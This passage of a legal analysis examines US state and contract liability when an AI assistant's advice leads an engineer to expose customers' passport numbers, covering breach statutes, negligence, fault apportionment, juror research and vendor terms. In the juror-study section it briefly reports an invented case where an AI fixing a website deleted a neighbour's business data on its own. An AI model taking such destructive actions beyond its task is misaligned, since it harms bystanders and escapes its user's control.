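The company must also tell the Californians about the breach. *Section 1798.82* of the California Civil Code (2022) requires this when an unauthorised person has acquired unencrypted personal information, or when the company reasonably believes so. The data covered includes passport numbers, according to *California*, a summary of the statute by the law firm Mintz. Constangy, another law firm, says the company has 30 calendar days from discovering the breach, and must also notify the attorney general if more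 than 500 residents are involved. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for telling the regulator will normally come first.

If the engineer had instead shared the folder only with the company's staff, California's notification duty would not arise merely because colleagues could read the files, since the duty depends on acquisition. The statute also has an exception for employees who acquire the data in good faith for the company's purposes. Perkins Coie describes a similar exception in Virginia's notification statute. A colleague who opened the folder while looking for a report would therefore not trigger a duty to notify in either state.

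An employee who copied the passport numbers to sell them would not be acting in good faith, so the company would have to notify the Californians, who could probably also sue over the theft. A colleague who read a celebrity's record out of curiosity is a harder case. The good-faith exception does not clearly apply, but the colleague may not have "acquired" anything by looking.

In Virginia, according to DWT, a company also need not notify residents if it reasonably believes that the breach has not caused and will not cause identity theft or other fraud. Under either state's statute, an internal exposure like Meta's, which lasted nearly two hours, would probably require no notice unless an employee took the data. The same exposure could be a personal data breach under the GDPR even if nobody viewed the data.

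### Controllers, processors and a vendor that only advised

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act is a typical state privacy statute. For most companies, it applies only if they handle data on at least 100,000 Virginians a year. Suppose the travel company had met that threshold and the 10,000 Californians had lived in Virginia.

The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-575. Definitions* defines controllers and processors almost as the GDPR does. Its *§ 59.1-578. Data controller responsibilities; transparency* requires the controller to maintain reasonable security suited to the volume and nature of the data. That duty would fall on the travel company.

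The processor's duties are narrower. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-579. Responsibility according to role; controller and processor* requires the processor to follow the controller's instructions and help the controller with security and breach notification. A binding contract must set out the instructions, the type of data and the length of the processing, among other things. As under the GDPR, each company's role under the Act depends on the facts of the specific processing.

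An advice-only vendor is therefore not a processor of the passport numbers here either, and has no duty under the Act to secure them or to warn the travel company about the folder.

#### The clause that shields one company from the other

The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-582. Limitations* protects companies that share personal data from responsibility for each other's violations. A company that lawfully discloses personal data is not responsible if the recipient later violates the Act, unless the company actually knew at the time of disclosure that the recipient intended to do so. The recipient is likewise not responsible for the sender's violations.

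Neither company needs this clause, or can use it, when the assistant only gives advice. The travel company did not disclose the passport numbers to the vendor, and its violation came from its own weak security. The vendor has no duty that it needs protection from.

The clause becomes relevant if the engineer pastes a page of passport numbers into the question. If the vendor then leaks that page, the travel company can argue that it is not responsible for the vendor's violation. The vendor can make the same argument about the open folder. The clause may not cover a company's own supplier, because it refers to a "third-party controller or processor", while the Act's definition of a third party excludes the processor. This may matter little in practice, since each company remains liable for breaking the duties of its own role.

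#### Enforcement in Virginia

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-584. Enforcement; civil penalty; expenses*, the attorney general must first give the company 30 days' notice, and cannot sue if it cures the violation and promises in writing not to commit any more. Penalties can reach $7,500 per violation. The section lacks the rule in California's section 1798.150 that improving security after a breach does not count as a cure. So the travel company could close the folder, encrypt the files, add a general block and argue that it had cured the violation.

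Residents cannot sue under the Act. According to Troutman Pepper's *Virginia* (2022), they can sue under the separate notification statute, but that would help them mainly if late notice had cost them money. The Act also excludes people acting in an employment context, so it would not apply if the folder had held employees' passport numbers. California's CCPA does protect employees.

#### Other state claims against the vendor

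California's right to sue is also hard to apply to a vendor that only gives advice. The state's reasonable-security statute, the California Civil Code's *Section 1798.81.5* (2023), concerns businesses that "own, license, or maintain" personal information. A supplier can sometimes be a defendant. In 2021 a federal court allowed a CCPA claim to proceed against Blackbaud, which supplied software to charities and schools, but Blackbaud stored the data that hackers stole.

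An attorney general could still pursue the vendor for deceiving its customers. Most states ban deceptive business practices, whether or not the business handles personal data. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI tools to hospitals, over allegedly misleading claims about how rarely its products made errors. The company paid no penalty but agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy and risks. The assistant's vendor could face a similar case if it had advertised its security advice as reliable when its own tests showed it was not. Giving bad advice without making a false claim would probably not be enough for such a case.

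### California's rules on audits and automated decisions

Since 1 January 2026, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) have included three sets of duties that could be relevant to an AI assistant used at work.

| Duty | Who has it | Main dates | The travel company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Businesses that process sensitive information, sell or share data, or do certain other risky processing | Before new processing starts; by 31 December 2027 for existing processing | Yes, because it stores passport numbers |
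| Cybersecurity audit | Mainly businesses above the revenue threshold that handle data on many Californians | First report by 1 April 2028 if 2026 revenue exceeds $100 million | Depends on its total number of Californian customers |
| Duties for automated decision-making | Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions about people | From 1 January 2027 | No, for storage advice |

#### Risk assessments

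The travel company needs a risk assessment because the regulations treat passport numbers as sensitive personal information. Using the assistant for general technical advice does not create this duty. But connecting the assistant to the folder would change how the company processes the passport numbers, and would probably require a new or updated assessment.

The deadline for existing processing comes from the online compliance guide *CCPA/CPRA Compliance Requirements for 2026*. Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates* (2026) says businesses begin submitting their documentation in April 2028. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) describes the documentation as a summary of the assessments and a statement that the business has completed them.

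#### Cybersecurity audits

A business above the revenue threshold needs an annual audit if, in the previous year, it processed personal information about at least 250,000 Californian consumers or households, or sensitive information about at least 50,000 consumers. A business that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data also needs one. The 10,000 people in the folder are too few to trigger the requirement, but the company may have many other Californian customers.

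The audit covers almost everything that went wrong in the invented case. Where applicable, the auditor must assess encryption, staff training, whether people and programs have only the access they need, and "change management" (procedures that stop system changes from undermining existing safeguards). The auditor can work for the company but must be independent of its security programme, and cannot rely mainly on what managers say.

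This list does not define reasonable security for a lawsuit, though claimants will probably treat it as a checklist. The audit report could also become strong evidence, because it must describe any gaps and set a timetable for fixing them. If a company learned in April that its engineers could make folders public and had done nothing by October, it would find it hard to call the exposure an isolated mistake.

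#### Automated decisions

The regulations define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who approves every recommendation without reading it would not meet this test.

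The engineer may not have met it either, if automation bias led them to open the folder without any real review. But the duties would still not apply, because the assistant processed no personal information and a storage setting is not a "significant decision", a term that covers lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. An assistant that rejected job applicants with no real human review would be covered, and its deployer would have to give notice before using it and generally offer a way to opt out. Coverage depends on the assistant's purpose, as it does under the EU's AI Act.

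New rules for workplace assistants do not seem close. In July 2026 the agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, listed no proposed regulations on its *Laws and regulations* page, although it was gathering views on employee data.

### Protection for following a security standard

Several states have laws that reward companies for adopting a recognised security standard, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, or the international standard ISO 27001. Most of these laws, often called safe harbours, give less protection than the name suggests.

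| State and year | What the company needs | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised standard | A defence to tort claims that inadequate security caused a breach |
| Utah, 2021 | A similar programme, in place when the breach happens | A defence to such claims, and sometimes to claims over its response or notification |
| Connecticut, 2021 | A similar programme that it actually follows | No punitive damages in such tort claims, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
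| Texas, 2025 | Fewer than 250 employees and a programme suited to its size | No punitive damages |

A company cannot use Utah's defence if it knew of a threat and failed to act on it in a reasonable time. In Texas, businesses with fewer than 20 employees need only basic measures such as password rules and staff training, while those with 100 or more must follow a full standard. In 2024, Tennessee limited class actions over cybersecurity incidents to cases of gross negligence or worse, whether or not the company follows a standard.

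The travel company would probably not qualify for Ohio's or Utah's defence, because a programme with no effective limits on access would not reasonably conform to any of the main standards. A company with a general block and a genuine approval process would have a much better chance, even after one mistaken approval. Its position would be weaker if its written programme required approvals but its engineers routinely applied the assistant's suggestions without them.

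These defences would not help much against claims by Californians, because they apply to claims under the enacting state's law or in its courts, and section 1798.150 has no equivalent. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1035* (2019) would originally have tied reasonable security to NIST standards, but legislators had removed its changes to the security statute and section 1798.150 by May of that year. A California court can still treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable security.

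### What states have collected

The most recent case clearly linked to wrong settings is against Perry Johnson subsidiaries that transcribe medical records. Smalley (2026) reports in *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* that they agreed on 6 November 2026 to pay four states $300,000, with another $9.7 million due if they fail to improve their security. A hacker had used an employee's login and taken unencrypted files on more than 13 million people. The company's monitoring software recorded the activity but, according to New York's attorney general, was so poorly configured that it did not alert the security team.

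Access rights were a more direct problem at Illuminate Education, a school-software company that paid California, Connecticut and New York $5.1 million in November 2025. Hackers had used a former employee's login, which the company had never disabled. Neither case involved an employee who opened data to the public by mistake, and it is unclear whether any state has penalised a company over an AI assistant's advice.

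A supplier can have to pay for a breach along with its client. In October 2026, the health network Boston Children's Health Physicians and its IT company, XTIUM, agreed to pay New York and Connecticut $2.7 million, according to *NY and CT get $2.7M settlement from health network BCHP* (Ledda, 2026). The states found that XTIUM's own safeguards were inadequate. XTIUM ran the health network's security, and the hackers reached 18 of XTIUM's clients' networks, so it was much more closely involved than a vendor whose assistant only answers questions. The health network had also ignored warnings. A 2023 audit had found that it lacked basic policies, and its security executives had known for at least two years that an archive of patient billing records was unencrypted.

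That settlement comes to about $3 for each of the nearly 888,000 residents affected. At the same rate, the travel company would pay about $30,000 for the 10,000 Californians. But smaller breaches can cost far more per person. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches $795,000 Settlement With Property Management Company* (2025) concerned thousands of residents, and the company had allegedly failed to protect their data and delayed notifying them. A state penalty in the hundreds of thousands of dollars is therefore plausible for the travel company, especially if it notifies people late. That would still be less than the $1.07 million minimum in a successful class action.

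## Divide fault between vendor and deployer in US courts

US tort law gives the passport holders their best chance of suing the vendor, because a claim for negligence or a defective product does not require the defendant to have held their data. It also lets a court assign a percentage of the fault to the vendor and to the travel company. The claim against the travel company is fairly strong, at least for customers who have lost money, but the claim against the vendor is much less certain. It is unclear whether any US court has decided a case in which an employee exposed other people's data by following an AI assistant's advice.

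The 10,000 Californians can already claim statutory damages from the travel company. A tort claim therefore matters most to someone with a large loss, or to everyone if the travel company cannot pay.

### What a negligence claim requires

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual elements of negligence as a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a close enough legal connection between the breach and the injury, and damage. The travel company is also responsible for its engineer's carelessness, because US employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work.

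| Element | Travel company | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to the passport holders | Likely in California, doubtful in some states | Unsettled |
| Breach | No general block on public folders, no encryption | Depends on how it tested and corrected the assistant |
| Causation | Either safeguard would have protected the data | The advice took effect only through the engineer's decision |
| Damage | Clear for fraud losses, harder for worry alone | The same, with a stronger objection to purely financial claims |

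### Whether a company owes strangers a duty

Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee bill analysis. Courts can make exceptions to this broad rule, but the travel company has a weak case for one because it collected the passport numbers and chose how to store them.

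Courts in other states disagree about whether organizations that hold personal data have a duty to protect it. In Dittman v. UPMC (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a hospital group had to take reasonable care of employee data that criminals later stole. In McConnell v. Department of Labor (2019), a Georgia state employee had made a mistake quite similar to the engineer's, emailing a spreadsheet containing the Social Security numbers of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients. Georgia's Supreme Court found no general duty to protect such information.

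The vendor will argue it dealt only with the travel company. It can cite Bily v. Arthur Young (1992), in which California's Supreme Court held that an auditor owes its general duty of care to its client and not to investors who rely on the audit. The court was concerned about liability far out of proportion to fault, a concern that also applies to a vendor paid €60,000 a year. But it also reasoned that investors can protect themselves, for example by commissioning their own checks. The passport holders could not protect themselves because they did not know the assistant existed.

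Lawsuits over breaches at software suppliers are the nearest precedents. The federal court that let the CCPA claim against Blackbaud proceed also allowed negligence claims, although most plaintiffs were donors, patients and students of Blackbaud's customers. Unlike the assistant's vendor, however, Blackbaud held the data.

The litigation over MOVEit, a file-transfer program, is a closer comparison. In 2023 criminals used a flaw in the program to take data from thousands of organisations, many of which ran it on their own servers. In July 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed negligence claims against the program's maker, Progress Software, to continue. Like the Blackbaud ruling, this decided only that the allegations, if true, were enough to support the claims.

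The MOVEit case helps the passport holders answer the objection that they had no relationship with the vendor, but it helps less with the other differences between the cases. Organisations bought MOVEit specifically to move sensitive files, and a flaw in the software itself let the criminals in. The assistant's vendor did not know what the folder held, and the assistant's advice exposed nothing until the engineer acted on it.

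### Carelessness and foreseeability

A plaintiff would rely on the travel company's missing safeguards to prove that it was careless. One bad answer is also not enough to prove that the vendor was careless. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because the host had not shown what a careful company would have done differently. The judge did not accept that releasing a system known to make mistakes is negligent in itself.

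The passport holders therefore need to identify a precaution the vendor could have taken. As in a German claim, the vendor's test results would be good evidence, especially if the vendor could have cheaply made the assistant ask whether the files had to stay private. Complaints from other customers about the same advice would also help.

Foreseeability concerns the kind of harm that careless conduct could cause, so the vendor need not have foreseen this particular leak. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that false AI output is a foreseeable engineering risk. It applies a simplified mathematical model of one part of a language model to invented legal citations, so it is weak evidence about storage advice. The published tests of insecure configurations are more relevant, but they also count against the travel company, which should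 have expected some bad advice when it gave engineers the assistant.

The vendor will mainly argue that the engineer's decision broke the chain of causation. US courts generally accept this only if the later act was unforeseeable or extraordinary, and following the assistant's advice was neither. Restrepo and colleagues point out that a run of correct answers builds trust just before a wrong one, which makes a failure to check even easier to foresee.

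As in the EU, the reply is stronger if the engineer recognised the danger. California also has a "sophisticated user" rule, under which a manufacturer need not warn trained professionals about dangers they should already know. The rule would probably cover a cloud specialist but might not cover an engineer who only maintains reports.

### Whether the loss is one the court can compensate

A claimant in federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and the court can remedy. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), where the credit files of 8,185 people wrongly linked them to a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose files had gone to outside businesses could claim damages, but the other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the false entry.

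By that reasoning, people whose data sat in an open folder that nobody downloaded would have little chance in federal court. Here someone did download the folder, which makes their position much better, although courts disagree about whether theft without misuse is enough for standing. Anyone who has lost money to fraud or paid for a new passport has a concrete injury. The vendor could still argue that the travel company's storage of the data caused that injury, but standing requires a looser causal link than liability does.

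State courts do not have to follow the federal test for standing. If the companies moved a class action from a California court to a federal one and the claimants lacked standing there, the federal court would normally send the case back.

#### The economic-loss rule

Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage. Under the economic-loss rule, a claimant often cannot recover for a purely financial loss, such as money a fraudster has taken. In Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), California's Supreme Court barred recovery in negligence by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak forced thousands of nearby residents from their homes.

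California makes an exception for a "special relationship". Among other things, courts ask whether the transaction was meant to affect the claimant and how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the loss. The customers gave their passport numbers to the travel company as part of a booking, so they have a reasonable argument for an exception against the company, but the vendor's sale of a general assistant was not meant to affect them.

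Pennsylvania is more generous to plaintiffs. Its Supreme Court held in Dittman that the rule does not bar a negligence claim when the duty exists independently of a contract. Whether a customer can recover anything from even a clearly careless vendor could therefore depend on which state's law applies.

### Product, service or speech

US product liability can also be strict, but it offers the passport holders little because the economic-loss rule usually applies here too. It would be more useful to someone physically injured by bad AI advice, if a court accepted that the advice came from a defective product.

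In the older cases, courts distinguished ideas from technical tools. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court in California held that the information in the book was not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product.

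Garcia v. Character Technologies concerned a boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that its output was protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no appeal ruling. According to Restrepo and colleagues, a New York trial court has also allowed product-liability and negligence claims over algorithmic design to proceed in Nazario v. ByteDance.

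The vendor of the travel company's assistant could argue that the complaint is about the content of an answer, as it was with the mushroom guide, and that selling access to the assistant is a service. The claimants could reply that engineers use such answers as working instructions, much as pilots use charts. Their argument is plausible if they can show that the assistant's design made it recommend excessive access. Restrepo and colleagues, who studied AI legal research, say that courts have no settled doctrine even for failures in that field.

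#### Lawsuits over reliance on AI advice

The closest pending lawsuit over AI advice concerns medicine. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT made him delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. He avoids two of the passport holders' biggest problems because he relied on the advice himself and suffered a physical injury.

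Litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the question of liability to strangers more directly. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow whose husband died in the attack counters that the First Amendment's free-speech protections do not shield the company, Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

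These are the parties' arguments, not rulings. A decision that AI vendors owe no duty to anyone but their users would seriously weaken the passport holders' claim. A narrower decision based on the shooter's deliberate crime would matter less, because the engineer meant no harm.

### How the damages are divided

Suppose a customer ignores the travel company's warning letter and then loses $1 million to a fraudster who used the stolen passport number. A jury finds the vendor 30% at fault, the travel company 60% and the customer 10%. Under comparative negligence, the customer's share reduces the award to $900,000. The rule on liability between the two companies then determines how much each may have to pay.

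| Rule | Most the vendor may have to pay | Most the travel company may have to pay | What the customer gets if the travel company has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Joint and several liability from 51% of the fault | $300,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 |

The customer can collect no more than $900,000 in total. If the vendor has to pay all of it under joint and several liability, it can normally seek $600,000 from the travel company. The rule therefore mainly determines which party bears the risk that another cannot pay.

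Some states divide an insolvent party's share among the other parties in proportion to their fault. The vendor and the customer would then bear the travel company's unpaid $600,000 in a ratio of three to one. The vendor would pay $750,000 in total, and the customer would recover that amount instead of $900,000.

California uses joint and several liability for financial losses but only several liability for harm such as distress. A vendor found 30% at fault for a Californian's $900,000 fraud loss could therefore have to pay all of it.

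The customer's own share of the fault can matter even more. In the few places that keep contributory negligence, such as Maryland, a customer who was 10% at fault would receive nothing. A more common rule bars recovery only when the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%, so it would not bar this customer's claim. Most of the passport holders did nothing careless and would have no share of the fault.

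The example leaves out the fraudster and the outsider who downloaded the data. Some states let a jury assign fault to absent criminals, which can reduce what each company owes under several liability.

### Where jurors put the assistant's share

An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages, but jurors may still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 199 US participants, each of whom judged two of four invented cases. Participants divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. The researchers call the company behind the AI the "deployer", but in this report it is the vendor.

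Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI in at least one. The later analysis covers the 97 individual judgments that gave the AI some blame. In 71 of them (73%), at least part of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the vendor.

That figure is based on the assumption that the vendor should absorb the AI's whole share. The researchers also used a more lenient test, which counts a shift only when the user or victim received more than a proportional increase. By that test, the shift occurred in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Three participants who began with identical answers show the difference.

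| Answer | Victim | Vendor | User | AI | Vendor's several share of a $1 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| Participant A, after the change | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $550,000 |
| Participant B, after the change | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $470,000 |
| Participant C, after the change | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $300,000 |

Participant B counts towards the 73% but not the 27%, because B's answer only scales up the original shares. Participant C counts towards both. C's answer cut the vendor's share below its starting point and, under comparative negligence, would also reduce the victim's award from $900,000 to $750,000.

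Next, the researchers explained how fault percentages determine payments and showed participants the resulting amounts as they typed. Some participants learned about rules with a threshold, such as the 51% rule. Only 10 of their 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the vendor's share from 10% to exactly 51% and justified this by assuming that the vendor had given a safety assurance, which the case description did not mention.

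Based on these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly supply or use generative AI. This would protect victims when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, but not when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments.

The results should carry limited weight in the travel company's case. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree and worked alone online, without lawyers' arguments, live witnesses or deliberation with other jurors. The experiment also had no group that answered again with the AI still available, so some participants may have changed their answers simply because they had second thoughts.

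The closest case differs too. A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and the AI deleted a neighbour's business data. The AI acted by itself, and the victim had ignored advice to make backups. Jurors might treat a travel company with technical staff more harshly than a restaurant owner, which would make them more likely to shift blame from the vendor to the company.

### New laws and proposals

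#### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The law will probably make little difference when the assistant only gives advice, because the vendor can blame the engineer and the missing block without claiming that the software acted alone. If the assistant had opened the folder itself, neither company could escape liability by making that claim. It is less clear whether a vendor may argue that an answer was unforeseeable because its model is unpredictable. The law expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, but this argument comes close to the prohibited claim that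 the software acted alone.

#### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved on 14 May 2026, requires courts to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It covers only claims under state anti-discrimination law, and only where automated technology materially influenced a decision about matters such as a job, a loan or health care. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

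Under Colorado's new AI law, the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. The law creates no new joint and several liability but leaves existing rules on it in place. It replaces an earlier AI statute whose enforcement had been suspended during a federal lawsuit (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, 2026).

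None of this affects the passport leak, which involved no discrimination and no decision about a customer. The rule could apply if the same assistant had ranked job applicants and a rejected applicant sued for discrimination.

#### The proposed AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties or, even if the developer was not careless, an unreasonably dangerous defect. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as "Introduced" in August 2026.

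Its definition of harm, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, includes financial injury and mental anguish, which would remove much of the economic-loss problem for the passport holders. They would still have to prove causation. For a design defect, they would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". The vendor could defend a claim over missing warnings by arguing that the danger of a public folder was obvious to an ordinary user.

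Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer on request if the developer was in the case and able to pay. The travel company did not substantially modify or intentionally misuse the system, so it could leave such a lawsuit even though its storage was insecure. The passport holders could probably still sue it separately under state law, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

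If both companies were liable under the bill, each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it had caused. The wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally extends beyond a defendant's own portion. In the $1 million example, a court could read the wording as limiting the vendor's liability to $300,000 or as making the vendor liable for $900,000.

#### Other bills

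The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), introduced in February, similarly distinguishes between developers and deployers. In Congress, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed civil and criminal liability for the developers and operators of AI agents involved in hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Their proposal seems unlikely to cover an assistant that only recommends a storage setting. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley supports new AI rules, unlike much of the Republican Party and the White House.

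A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its final wording, the draft could strengthen a claim against the vendor while displacing AB 316.

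## Recover the cost from the vendor or an insurer by contract

If the travel company compensates its customers, it can usually recover any of that money from the vendor only under their contract. The GDPR's right of recourse does not apply to a vendor that only gave advice, the new Product Liability Directive provides compensation only to individuals, and the AI Act provides none. The company could sue for negligence, but vendors' standard terms limit those claims too. With the usual liability cap, it would recover at most €60,000 of a €3 million loss. Its own insurance could pay far more if the policy has no AI exclusion and the company described its security accurately when it applied.

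### The vendors' standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the Services Agreement of OpenAI and the general terms of Google Cloud (2025) differ little on the main points.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | No warranty | No warranty, but the service must match its documentation | No warranty |
| Customer's duty to check answers | Must evaluate them, with human review where appropriate | Solely responsible for evaluating them | Not among the general customer duties |
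| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same | The same |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, fraud |
| Indirect loss | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions that include gross negligence and breach of OpenAI's security measures | Excluded |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
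| Higher cap for data breaches | None | None | None |

The OpenAI column reflects the May 2025 agreement, which OpenAI has since replaced. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, records the same 12-month cap and quotes the same exceptions in the version dated 1 January 2026.

These terms are typical. According to figures from the contract-data company TermScout, published by Stanford's CodeX centre in March 2025, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 17% promised that the product would match its documentation.

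Anthropic also requires customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. If the travel company never told its engineer this, it may itself have broken the contract, which would weaken its claim.

#### Who indemnifies whom

An indemnity is a promise to cover what another party owes to an outsider. All three vendors offer one for intellectual-property claims, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI caps it. If the assistant's answer had included someone else's copyrighted code, the vendor might have paid the copyright owner's entire claim, but the vendor makes no such promise for claims by people whose data the answer exposes.

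Even the copyright promise is limited. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude cases where the customer ignored relevant safety features or modified the output. Google's version covers only paid use, according to a clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

The customer also gives indemnities, and one of them could leave the travel company worse off. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to "Customer Content", which includes the assistant's answers. The cap does not limit indemnities. If passport holders won $900,000 from a vendor with this clause, the vendor could try to recover all of it from the travel company, which could recover only a year's fees from the vendor. The company would have a reasonable defence, because courts in California usually require clear wording before they make one party pay for the other's negligence.

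### Data the vendor handles and advice it gives

A business customer normally accepts two sets of terms. The data-processing agreement, which Article 28 of the GDPR requires, governs personal data the vendor handles for the customer. The general terms govern everything else, including bad advice.

In its data-processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) agrees to protect customers' data, report any personal data breach without undue delay, and help customers meet their own legal duties. But the addendum defines a breach as one affecting data that OpenAI, or someone acting for it, stores, transmits or otherwise processes. The open folder falls outside that definition when the assistant only gives advice.

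| Event | Data-processing agreement | General terms |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer opens the folder on the assistant's advice | Does not cover the passport numbers | The company was responsible for evaluating the answer |
| The vendor leaks a page of passport numbers that the engineer pasted into a question | The vendor must report the breach and help | The cap applies |
| A connected assistant opens the folder itself | Covers the records the vendor processes | The company may be responsible for the assistant's actions |

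OpenAI's data-processing addendum forms part of the main agreement, so claims under it count toward the same liability cap. If OpenAI leaked the pasted page by breaking its security commitments, the travel company could claim indirect as well as direct losses, but no more than €60,000 in total unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent.

OpenAI's November 2026 service terms make customers responsible for what its "agentic features" do and for overseeing them. A vendor whose assistant takes actions, such as opening a folder, may have more duties under the GDPR than one whose assistant only gives advice, even though its contract makes the customer responsible.

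### What the travel company could recover

The €60,000 is a maximum, and the company faces several obstacles before that cap matters. If the company is in the European Economic Area and its contract has the same terms as Anthropic's, Irish law governs the contract.

The company must first identify a promise that the vendor broke. A wrong answer from the assistant is not enough, because the vendor never promised correct answers. If the vendor falsely stated in the order form that it had tested the assistant's security advice, that statement would help the company a great deal.

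The vendor will then argue that compensation paid to the travel company's customers is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. The company can reply that a leak and the customers' claims are the natural result of advice to make a folder public. This argument is reasonable, but the vendor could answer that it did not know what the folder contained.

The company's own carelessness would also reduce the award, because Ireland's Civil Liability Act 1961 divides responsibility for breaches of contract as well as torts. If an arbitrator found the vendor 30% responsible for a €3 million loss, the vendor's share would be €900,000, which the cap would then reduce to €60,000.

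| Contract terms and circumstances | Most the company can recover | Share of the €3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 months' fees | €60,000 | 2% |
| The same cap, three months into a contract with monthly payments | €15,000 | 0.5% |
| Negotiated cap of ten times the annual fee | €600,000 | 20% |
| No cap, because the vendor was grossly negligent | €900,000 | 30% |

The total would reach €3 million only if everyone affected in Germany claimed successfully. If only 5% did, the vendor's 30% share would be €45,000, which is below the cap, so the disclaimers would be the main obstacle to recovering it.

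Legal costs could make either claim pointless. Anthropic's terms require 45 days of informal negotiation and then arbitration, which takes place in Dublin for European customers. The company could easily spend much of €60,000 on lawyers, experts and the arbitrator.

### Legal limits on the terms

#### Unfair terms and gross negligence

Whether a cap is enforceable depends heavily on which country's law governs the contract. German courts review standard terms even in contracts between companies. They generally refuse to enforce a term that limits liability for gross negligence, or one that caps compensation for breach of an essential duty below the loss the parties could typically foresee. If a cap fails this test, the ordinary liability rules apply without a cap.

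Irish law gives companies much more freedom than German law does to limit their liability to each other. A German company that accepts Irish law may therefore lose its best argument against the cap. In negotiating these contracts, the choice of law deserves as much attention as the amount of the cap.

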